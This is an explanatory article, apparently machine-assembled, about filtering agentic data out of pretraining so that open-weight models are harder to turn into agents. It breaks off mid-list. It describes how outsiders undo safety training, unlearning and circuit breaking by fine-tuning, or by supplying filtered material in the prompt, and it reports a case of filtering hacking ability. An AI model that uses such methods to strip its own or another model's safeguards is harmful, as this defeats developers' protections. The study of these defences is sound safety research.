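# Filtering agent trajectories, tool-call data and execution traces out of pretraining

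## What is agentic training data, and where does it enter a model's training?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and it can write text or code by adding one token after another. The same model can also work as an agent when another program, the harness, runs it in a loop. In each round, the model acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, receives the results and chooses its next action. Agentic training data, or agentic data, are the records from which models learn to work this way. They include full logs of agents' work, single requests to outside software, and other records of acting on an environment.

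Openly released models might be safer if developers kept agent trajectories, tool-call data and step-by-step records of programs running out of the text that a model first learns from. The hope is that such a model would answer questions well but be hard for outsiders to turn into an agent. Whether this could work depends partly on the order in which a model learns things, because outsiders can only add to the training that the developer completed before release.

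### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code to a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. For each token x_t, the training software computes a loss, −log p(x_t | the earlier tokens), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. GLM-5, a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University whose weights anyone can download, was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Pretraining passages are kept short to save computing power, usually 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* by the NVIDIA researchers Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026).

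Midtraining comes next. The term is recent and still has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to a report of an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a bridge between pretraining and post-training, which covers everything after midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds that it uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. In practice, the developer continues the same next-token training on selected data, often billions of tokens and often in much longer passages. GLM-5's midtraining used 1.55 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the total. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little practice in following instructions.

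Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that practice by training the model to imitate chosen demonstrations. The loss is the same as before, except that each token now has a weight w_t of 1 or 0, and the training software minimises the sum of −w_t log p(x_t | the earlier tokens). Giving a token weight 0 is called loss masking. The token still serves as context, but the model is not trained to produce it. The GLM-5 team uses loss masking on flawed agent logs, keeping the mistakes in the record with weight 0 so that the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them.

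In reinforcement learning (RL), usually the last stage, the model makes its own attempts at tasks. An automatic check, such as a software test, usually scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. GLM-5 went through three rounds of RL, one each for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour as an assistant.

A developer decides what goes into all four stages until release. After that, anyone with the weights can run SFT and RL again with their own data and tests, and can resume midtraining if they can pay for it. They cannot change the pretraining without starting over from random weights, which would mean discarding the released model. Some developers release more than one starting point. For example, the Qwen team published both the base and the instruction-tuned weights of its coding model (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026).

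An outsider may be able to get a model to use tools without training it. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into prompting, supervised training and reward-driven training. Prompting leaves the weights fixed. The instructions describe the tools, perhaps with an example, and the harness passes the model's requests to the tools. This is easy to set up, though Hu and colleagues note that it is slow and often brittle on long tasks. To stop an outsider, a filter would therefore have to leave the model bad at using tools when prompted, as well as expensive to train to use them.

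In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can only make this difficult. The relevant measure is therefore how much data and compute an outsider needs to bring a released model to a given level of agent performance.

### Trajectories, tool calls and execution traces

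An invented example shows what the filter would have to find. The Python function below should add up the prices in a shopping basket, but it skips the first one.

```python
1  def total(prices):
2      s = 0
3      for p in prices[1:]:
4          s = s + p
5      return s
```

Suppose an agent gets the job of repairing it. An agent trajectory is the full record of one agent run. It opens with the instruction ("The basket total is too low. Find the fault and fix it.") and the definitions of the available tools, and goes on with the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses:

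| Step | Reasoning | Action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests should show how far off the total is. | `run_tests("test_basket.py")` | 1 failed: expected 9, got 5 |
| 2 | The total is short by 4. The code may be dropping an item. | `read_file("basket.py")` | The five lines of the function |
| 3 | The loop starts at the second price. | `edit_file("basket.py", "prices[1:]", "prices")` | File saved |
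| 4 | The repair needs a check. | `run_tests("test_basket.py")` | 1 passed |

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) formalizes the agent loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, retrieves any relevant memory m_t, and samples an action a_t from the model's distribution π(a | o_t, m_t). If the action passes the system's checks, the system executes it, and the changed environment produces the next observation.

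A tool call is a structured request by which a model asks outside software to do something. The request is often in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, and it has to fit a schema, which lists the fields that the tool expects and their types. For the test tool the schema might read:

```json
{
  "name": "run_tests",
  "description": "Run one test file and return the result.",
  "parameters": {
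    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

And the call in step 1 would be:

```json
{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"path": "test_basket.py"}}
```

The harness can check the call against the schema before running it, and reject it if the path is missing or if a number appears in place of the file name.

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of a program running, with the line executed and the values of the variables. For the faulty function and a basket of 4, 3 and 2 it looks like this:

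```text
call    total(prices=[4, 3, 2])
line 2  s=0
line 3  s=0  p=3
line 4  s=3  p=3
line 3  s=3  p=2
line 4  s=5  p=2
line 3  loop ends
line 5  return 5
```

An execution trace records steps that the computer would repeat on every run, with no decisions in them, so a model trained on traces learns to predict what code will do. A tool call records a decision in a fixed format, but not its outcome. A trajectory joins a goal to a series of decisions and their consequences, including the failed test that led the agent to look for the fault. Singhal and colleagues add trajectories to their midtraining data to teach multi-step tool use, the testing of changes and recovery from failure, which ordinary code and documentation rarely show. A JSON format is probably easy to teach again after release, but the habits in a trajectory may be harder to replace, so it matters which of these records a filter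 removes.

Real trajectories are often far longer than the example. In an early snapshot of NVIDIA's collection, 17% of the 859,176 trajectories had a single turn by the model and about 14% had more than fifty. In the midtraining data for *TrajLong* (2026), a study of training on long agent records, coding trajectories averaged about 83,000 tokens and search trajectories about 66,000, compared with 5,500 for the other documents in the mix. Most of that length is context, such as tool output, so with loss masking the model trained on only 23% of the tokens in the coding trajectories and 10% in the search trajectories.

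### A model that stays a tool

Proposals for capable AI systems that do not act predate today's language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* distinguished a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, from an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools anyway, because they do not have to wait for a human and they learn better when they can choose their own data and computations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* with Scientist AI, a proposed design that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.

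Karnofsky's version relied on the programmer, who can leave out the execution step if the software plans and executes in separate steps. This gives little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can add the missing step, which is roughly what a harness is. Bengio and colleagues would change the training objective. The filtering proposal is more modest than either. It keeps the usual architecture and objective and changes only the training data, in the hope that the model will perform badly as an agent even after somebody has built a harness around it.

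The case for trying to filter out this data is strongest for open-weight models, because any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor its use, add restrictions or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues point out that none of this works once people have downloaded a model, and that users can trivially switch off any external filter that comes with it.

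Branwen also writes in his essay that he had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training on only large collections of text. Novels, forum threads and bug reports are full of people who pursue goals and react to setbacks. If a model can learn much of what an agent needs from such text, removing agent logs will achieve less than supporters of the proposal hope.

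### Developers are adding the data

Leading developers of open models are adding agent data to training instead of filtering it out. The GLM-5 team describes midtraining as the stage for "agentic and long-context capacity" and divides it into three steps: 1 trillion tokens in passages of up to 32,000 tokens, 500 billion at up to 128,000, and 50 billion at up to 200,000. Synthetic agent trajectories, which the developer generated for this purpose, make up a larger share of the later steps. Midtraining also includes about 160 billion tokens built from software problem reports and the code changes that addressed them.

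The Qwen team midtrained Qwen3-Coder-Next on "trillions of tokens", about 600 billion of them from whole code repositories. The team also had a larger model work through synthetic programming tasks in six harnesses, discarded the runs that failed or contained malformed tool calls, and added the rest to the midtraining data. Within a single harness, scores rose steadily as the team added midtraining tokens.

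These totals cover the entire midtraining stage, and neither team reports how many of the tokens were trajectories. The Qwen team writes that most of its corpus was natural data, with as little synthetic material as necessary. Where developers give a breakdown, trajectories are a minority of the tokens, at 10% in NVIDIA's recipe and 25% in the *TrajLong* mix. A developer who wanted a less agentic model could drop the trajectories and keep the repositories, although repositories and problem reports may teach some of the same skills.

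The main pretraining stage contains little data added specifically to train agents. Singhal and colleagues write that pretraining corpora usually hold "almost no agent interactions", for practical reasons. Long trajectories do not fit into passages of 8,000 tokens, and pretraining normally applies no loss masking, so the model would also be trained to predict every file listing and error message that a tool returned. To filter agentic data from a model built this way, a developer would need to leave out the data it would otherwise add at midtraining, which is easy, and also find whatever agentic material has ended up in the web pages and code of the pretraining corpus.

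### How developers score agents

Developers measure agent skill with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Eight of them matter for the evidence on filtering.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, which people have checked for solvability |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Do the same for 300 reports from projects in other programming languages |
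| SWE-bench Pro | Complete 731 longer and harder software tasks |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete 89 varied tasks through a command line (versions 2.0 and 2.1) |
| DeepSWE | Complete long software tasks that the benchmark's makers wrote from scratch |
| BFCL | Produce the right tool call, with the right arguments, for a given request (Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard) |
| tau2-bench | Handle simulated customer-service cases under a company's rules, where agent and customer can both act |
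| MCP-Universe | Complete tasks with real services that offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard |

The usual score is pass@1, the average success rate over single attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Hu and colleagues describe a shift in the field from testing for correct calls to testing for complete tasks. A filtered model may score low on BFCL only because it does not know the call format. If it writes valid calls but still scores low on SWE-bench, that would suggest a problem beyond the format.

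### No direct test so far

Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no experiment that removed agentic data from pretraining to make a model harder to train as an agent, and no detailed proposal for one. Such work may exist under another name or inside a company.

The most closely related studies filter out knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text on dual-use biology makes it harder to teach a model the subject later through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the corpus and also, during pretraining, repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) deals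 with agent trajectories, but it studies the removal of harmful actions from fine-tuning data, which leaves the tool-use format in place.

The results on biology and medicine may not apply to agents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering but fails for simple tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it works for dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. A coding agent's skills seem to fall into this category, because they overlap heavily with those of a good programming assistant.

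The remaining evidence comes from developers who added agentic data and measured the benefit. In such a comparison, two copies of one model go through midtraining, one with agentic data and one without, and then both get the same SFT of T tokens. The difference between their benchmark scores, S_with(T) − S_without(T), is the gain from adding the data, and so also how much lower a model scores if it never had the data. Singhal and colleagues ran one such comparison, with and without trajectories in the midtraining mix.

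The handicap at one value of T doesn't show how much extra training the outsider would need to close the gap. To measure that, one would have to keep fine-tuning the second model until it caught up, at some larger number of tokens T′ where S_without(T′) = S_with(T). The extra training is then T′ − T tokens. A gap of five points might close after a little more SFT or might never close, and one cannot tell which from a comparison at a single T.

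Reading these results in reverse, to estimate the effect of filtering, can understate or overstate that effect. The developers' comparison models had ordinary pretraining, with whatever agentic material the web contains, so a thoroughly filtered model might start further behind than they did. But the developers also held the fine-tuning data fixed to make the comparison fair, whereas an outsider could choose data to fill exactly the gap the filter left. Some comparisons also set a model with midtraining against one with none, and the difference there cannot be attributed to the agentic data alone, because the first model also trained for longer.

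## Why might leaving data out make a model harder to retrain?

Developers usually try to make a model safe after pretraining, either by training it to refuse certain requests or by applying unlearning methods, which try to erase a subject from the weights. According to *Deep Ignorance*, once the weights are public, outsiders can consistently undo the existing methods with a few hundred or fewer steps of fine-tuning (updates of the weights). The likely reason is that this later training changes how a model uses what it knows but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a little more training brings it back. If the model never saw the material, an outsider has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

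Hopes for filtering out agentic data rest on this reasoning, and the best evidence for it comes from biology. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025.

### Teaching biology to a model that never saw it

The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a midtraining mix with more instructional and specialist material. One model was trained on the unfiltered data, and the others on the same number of tokens from filtered data, a little of it repeated to make up for what the filter had removed.

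The filter could work in two stages. The first used a blocklist of technical terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents judged whether each remaining document was about the dangerous material or ordinary biology. This stage used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

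In the main pretraining stage, the team skipped the second check and dropped every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the total. One filtered model got the same treatment in midtraining and lost 9.36% of the documents. For another filtered model, the classifier put the harmless documents back in midtraining, and the loss was 4.96%. Dropping every blocklisted document is a blunt way to remove a narrow subject, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

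The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

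The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered-out subject, in roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The team estimates that they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, as an innocent user might do, taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. The same training soon eroded circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen topics.

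Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used to train the model. The team concedes that this "is not a very large amount", since anyone able to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. It expects the data to be harder to get than the computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and real weapons data would probably need rarer expertise.

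Agent data is much less scarce. At the average length of the coding trajectories in the *TrajLong* study, 305 million tokens is about 3,700 trajectories, and NVIDIA's collection holds more than 200 times as many. Agent training routinely uses far larger budgets than the one the biology filter withstood. If the biology filter holds because data is scarce, a filter on agent logs would not have that advantage.

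### When the missing material is in the prompt

Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but well when the prompt included the right one. Circuit breaking made models fail this open-book test, so the paper recommends combining it with filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

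This weakness may be tolerable for biology. The team argued that if the material is easy to search for, a person could find and read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. The weakness is more serious for agents, because an agent's prompt always describes its tools. Before the model took its first step, the prompt would supply whatever a filter had removed about a particular tool or call format.

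A prompt is less likely to supply good working habits. In the faulty basket function example, the agent ran the tests before changing the code and again after fixing it. A prompt can include an instruction to do this, but whether the model still follows it forty turns later, after several failures and a lot of tool output, probably depends more on training.

### Finer filters and larger models

*Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, which wastes good text and can miss short passages on the unwanted subject in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed single tokens and short spans. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect changed with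 size.

The token filter had two versions. Loss masking let the model read medical tokens as context but did not train it to predict them. Removal replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model did not see it at all. For the same reduction in medical ability, both versions reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

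Rathi and Radford measure the handicap as a compute slowdown. This is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size.

These figures apply to the model at release. A different, much smaller multiple applies to an outsider who fine-tunes it. Rathi and Radford also measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one, using RMU, a leading unlearning method, as the baseline for comparison.

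| How the developer suppressed medicine | Slowdown at release | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | not applicable | 1 |
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by removal | over 7,000 | 13 |

Token filtering by loss masking fell in between, needing 3 times as many tokens as RMU to catch up. Going from document filtering to token removal multiplied the handicap at release by more than 200 but the catch-up tokens by only about nine. Larger models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. A filter can therefore look more effective as models grow, even while it becomes proportionally easier for an outsider to undo. For open-weight models, the right-hand column matters most.

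The gap between masking and removal suggests that a model learns something useful from text it only reads as context. A developer who left agent logs in the corpus and masked only the actions would therefore probably lose part of the protection, since the tool output and instructions would still show the model what agent work looks like. Token removal might suit web pages that mix ordinary explanation with a few tool calls, such as programming tutorials, where a filter could blank the calls and keep the rest.

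Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report more modest results in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The drop was a third of the model's margin over chance, but that margin was small to begin with. Tests on prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues did not test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, and they list this as future work.

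### Knowledge, propensities and skills

Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, but after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered models. *Deep Ignorance* also tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

The team explains the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as a scientific or engineering fact, is precise and comes from a small part of the training documents. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request, and a model can show it without any precise knowledge. The team hypothesizes that filtering can build durable safeguards against unwanted knowledge. It considers filtering insufficient for propensities, and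 speculates that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to resist it well. The team is right to present these ideas tentatively, because the biology and toxicity results come from different models, data and attacks.

The ability to act as an agent is a skill that fits neither description well. Part of it looks like knowledge. The format of a tool call is an arbitrary convention that a model cannot deduce from novels or recipes, though it is small and easy to supply. Other parts, such as persisting after a failure or checking one's work, look more like propensities, because examples of people doing these things are spread across all kinds of text rather than confined to a small set of documents.

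Fields also differ in how their pieces depend on one another. WMDP-Bio has a question about which mutations appeared when the H5N1 flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The answer comes from an experiment, so a model cannot work it out from unrelated text. Knowing the answer also doesn't help much with the next question, which is about a different virus. To restore a field like this, an outsider has to supply many separate facts, and the model will still lack any that the fine-tuning data leaves out.

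The agent that repaired the basket function had to understand the instruction, read Python, interpret a failed test and guess that the total was too low because an item was missing. A model can learn all of this from ordinary code, manuals and forum threads, which a developer who wants a good programming assistant will keep. Agent logs add practice in combining these abilities in a loop. Since every log shows the same loop, a few thousand might teach a filtered model most of it, even if the filter removed millions.

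Rathi and Radford give two reasons to take this view seriously. First, their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but some text improves an ability without containing any of the relevant knowledge, and such a filter will miss it. Second, GPT-2 was trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French, and a suitable prompt could still get basic French out of it. They describe post-training in general as simply eliciting what the model learned in pretraining. If planning and tool use are already present in the model, leaving out the agent logs removes only a convenient way to elicit them.

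The best reply is that a model can have the parts of a skill and still not perform it reliably. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will finish about 61% of such tasks. At 97% per step, it will finish about 22%. A filter that lowered per-step accuracy by two points, too little to notice in a chat, would therefore cut the success rate on long tasks by almost two-thirds. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but recovery is one of the habits that agent logs teach. The outsider retraining the model would also need to regain only those two points to restore the higher success rate.

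A behaviour missing from the pretraining data may also be slow to teach later. If the model almost never makes a good attempt, RL has little to reward, and some researchers think RL mainly sharpens behaviour a model already has. Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this problem by showing the behaviour directly. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for long, unusual tasks where good demonstrations are hard to find, and looks much weaker for short tasks with familiar tools.

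The biology results in *Deep Ignorance* don't settle whether filtering out agent data would make a model harder to retrain. Much of the resistance in that paper plausibly came from the number of separate facts that retraining had to restore, and agent work involves far fewer. The fact that a model trained without virology papers resisted retraining for 10,000 steps is therefore not a good reason to expect the same of a model trained without agent logs.

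### Moonshot's attempt to filter hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model intended for open release, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to hack. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed data related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and the RL tasks but kept general coding. This is a fair parallel to removing agent logs and keeping code, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills.

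The company compared the filtered model with a similar version that had kept the data. In the test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an agent receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. It has to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choice. The version with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%.

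Most of the skill survived, although the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and harder tasks might have shown a wider gap. The model still succeeded four times out of five, which makes it a capable attacker. It also did considerably better on this test than its predecessor, Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the later training.

K3 offers some support for the other side. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploiting software. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. K3 would then have seen plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. If this explanation is right,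 K3's strong coding ability did not make it strong at hacking, and the missing demonstrations left a gap in its abilities.

Comparing the two models suggests that missing examples can limit a model's skill, but that enough general training can later teach much of it anyway. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including RL across hundreds of domains. Few outsiders could afford that much compute.

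The comparison is also weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. Maier traces the removed material to midtraining and RL, and since K3.1 Pro builds on K3, it presumably retained what K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have weakened the model more. Moonshot also compared the two versions as they were at the end of training and did not report how much fine-tuning the filtered version would need to match the unfiltered one.

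### Is filtering worth the trouble?

O'Brien (2026), who led the research for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a LessWrong post that filtering alone is not enough to protect open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply that material in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he worries that it "painted a too rosy picture". He now thinks it should have presented the failure under attack first and the successful prevention second.

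He has also changed his mind about the paper's argument that a model adds little if the user could find the same information by searching. He attributes his earlier view to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, he knew how to code and still got "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock. This applies directly to filtering agentic data, because people use agents mainly for labour. A hundred copies of a model working overnight are no less useful to people who could do the job themselves.

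Readers of the post disagreed about whether anyone was making the mistake O'Brien described. One asked which companies treat filtering as a robust solution. Another thought the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models anyway. O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro in reply, a model he considers far from trivial. He found its measured reduction in hacking ability weak, despite headlines suggesting otherwise, and the measurements support his view.

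When the paper was released in 2025, one commenter objected that a clever enough model could reconstruct a missing subject from general physics and chemistry, and that the only way to prevent this would be to damage the general reasoning that makes the model useful. The commenter granted that the models of the time were poor at such reconstruction, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the study could not have tested the idea. Today's models reason much better, so the objection is stronger now. It is stronger still for agents, because working out how to use an unfamiliar tool from its documentation takes much less invention than designing a weapon from first principles.

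Another commenter wished that developers would filter out programming altogether but doubted they would, since coding is one of the main reasons people pay for these systems. O'Brien replied that he was interested in removing only knowledge of cyberattacks and leaving ordinary software engineering intact. He thought this might well be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology before trying it. Moonshot's result suggests that removing only the cyberattack knowledge is indeed difficult.

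Running a filter takes little compute. The main drawback is that it removes useful text along with the unwanted text. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, it harmed ordinary chemistry and biology more than other harmless subjects. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology, the subject next to the one they removed. The *Deep Ignorance* team limited such losses in its weaker filter by filling the gaps with harmless documents that contained some of the same terms. For agentic data, the neighbouring subject is programming, the ability developers are least willing to lose, and a filter broad enough to matter could damage it.

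A filter that takes few resources to run can be worth having even if it only delays an attacker, as long as nobody relies on it alone. O'Brien argues that a robust defence would have to stop an open model from learning the target material or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and he says the science for this does not yet exist. Such a model is at least conceivable for weapons biology, and circuit breaking achieved part of it. The equivalent for agents would be a model that cannot follow the instructions for a tool it has just read about, which would make it of little use to most programmers.

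## How would a filter find agentic data?

A filter has to find agent logs in a corpus of billions of documents. Recall and precision measure how well it does this. Recall is the share of all agentic documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are agentic. Flagging more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Several developers have published pipelines for collecting agentic data, and a filter could use the same tools to find data to remove. Missed data matters more for a filter, though, because the model trains on it. A collector can miss half the good material on the web and still end up with a large dataset.

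### Excluding known sources

The easiest method is to keep a list of agentic datasets and exclude them by name, without opening their files. Many trajectories come in published datasets such as *TOUCAN* (2025), which contains 1.5 million examples that three language models produced in two agent frameworks.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a list in *MidTool* to keep test questions out of a 20.3-billion-token midtraining corpus they built to teach models tool use. Their software skips every code repository on a list of known agent benchmarks, including BFCL, tau2-bench and MCP-Universe, and they add names as new benchmarks appear. A list of agent datasets would also need regular updates.

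Jiang and colleagues note that copies of benchmark material could still get past a list of names through web pages, PDFs or text written by another model, so they also searched the finished corpus for phrases shared with the benchmarks. The search flagged fewer than 20 passages, all of them false alarms from ordinary pages about function calling and APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests). This kind of search finds only near-verbatim copies of a known original, and most agent logs on the web have no known original to compare against.

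Excluding whole sources also removes some records that are not trajectories. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) started from 345,667 records in 21 collections. At least 18,294 of those records held only the result of a run, and at least 1,308 contained no real action by an agent. Losses on this scale hardly matter, and the bigger limitation is that most datasets a developer knows by name would be in its pretraining data only if it had added them on purpose.

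### Matching formats

A filter can also look for the structure of an agent log, such as the "name" and "arguments" fields of a JSON tool call or the role labels (user, assistant, tool) on chat messages. The cleaning rules in *TrajLong* could almost serve as a definition of such a log. They require a user request, at least five messages besides the system's instructions, and at least one tool call paired with a response. A filter could remove records that meet these conditions and still keep a manual that shows a single sample call.

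The rules work in *TrajLong* because the team first converted all its records to one format. Web pages don't share a single format. NVIDIA's collection alone covers more than ten harnesses, and Singhal and colleagues kept each harness's instructions and tool definitions. A format filter would need patterns for all of them, and more patterns for every new harness.

Some trajectories have no distinctive markers left. Jiang and colleagues rewrote their trajectories as plain chat text, without the special tokens that normally separate turns, so a search for those tokens would miss them all. The repair of the basket function in the earlier table also contains no JSON.

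Role labels can be misleading too. In the logs behind *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), most messages labelled "user" after the first one contain terminal output. A filter that looked for messages labelled "tool" would misclassify such a log as a conversation between a person and an assistant. The team used a language model to select good trajectories and instructed it to read each one in full rather than rely on counts of keywords or commands.

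A format filter can remove logs that would not teach a model to be a competent agent. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), a study of shopping agents, separates logs in which the language model issues the tool calls from logs in which an ordinary Python program issues them and the model only classifies, scores or comments. According to the study, training on the program-driven logs does not produce a competent agent, because they contain no agent decisions to imitate. Both kinds are full of tool calls, so a format filter would remove both.

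### The curly-bracket rule

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a crude format filter that Google researchers used to build C4, a corpus for training their T5 language model. They took the text of one web crawl, from April 2019, and tried to keep only natural English. They dropped every page that contained a curly bracket ("{"), because it is common in programming languages and rare in prose. They also deleted every line with the word "Javascript" and every line that didn't end in closing punctuation. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

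The bracket rule has nearly perfect recall for JSON tool calls, because every JSON object opens with a curly bracket. It would catch both the schema and the call from the basket example, but miss the faulty Python function, the execution trace and the table of the agent's steps, which contain no curly brackets. Its precision is very low, because it would remove even a long, useful article for quoting one line of JavaScript.

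The filtering also affected how T5's tokenizer handled code. The researchers built its vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces largely from the filtered text. In *Flan-T5 tokenizer supports neither Chinese nor many code-related tokens*, michaelroyzen, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, later reported that the tokenizer of a T5 descendant could not handle curly brackets, line breaks or tabs. Someone agreed in a reply that T5's tokenizer was not well suited to coding. The bracket rule probably explains the missing curly brackets, but the missing line breaks and tabs may have a different cause. *RAP-Gen* (2023) reports that a tokenizer made for code produces sequences 30% to 45% shorter than T5's. A developer who filters agentic data should still build the vocabulary from unfiltered text, because leaving characters out would hamper honest programmers and hardly slow an outsider, who can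 add them back.

The bracket rule is still in use. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, tested C4's rules separately. The bracket rule and a rule on word length each improved benchmark scores slightly and removed between 2.8% and 4.3% of the tokens. FineWeb kept every C4 rule it tested except the one on closing punctuation, which removed about 30% of the tokens.

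Jiang and colleagues drew their web pages from FineWeb, which excludes pages containing curly brackets. They still found 4.4 billion tokens worth using to teach models about tools. Banning curly brackets removes JSON but leaves a great deal of writing about how software works.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a fixed pattern. MidTool's pipeline for web pages and PDFs combines one with simpler rules in four steps:

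1. The software compares each document with a list of programming terms and its web address with patterns typical of documentation sites. Code-like structure counts in a document's favour. This screen is deliberately loose.
2. A small classifier called fastText scores whatever passes. Another language model had labelled its training examples, drawn from a million web documents and three million PDFs. The positive examples included documentation, tutorials, configuration guides and debugging traces.
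3. Quality rules discard documents that are too short, too full of symbols or mostly raw code.
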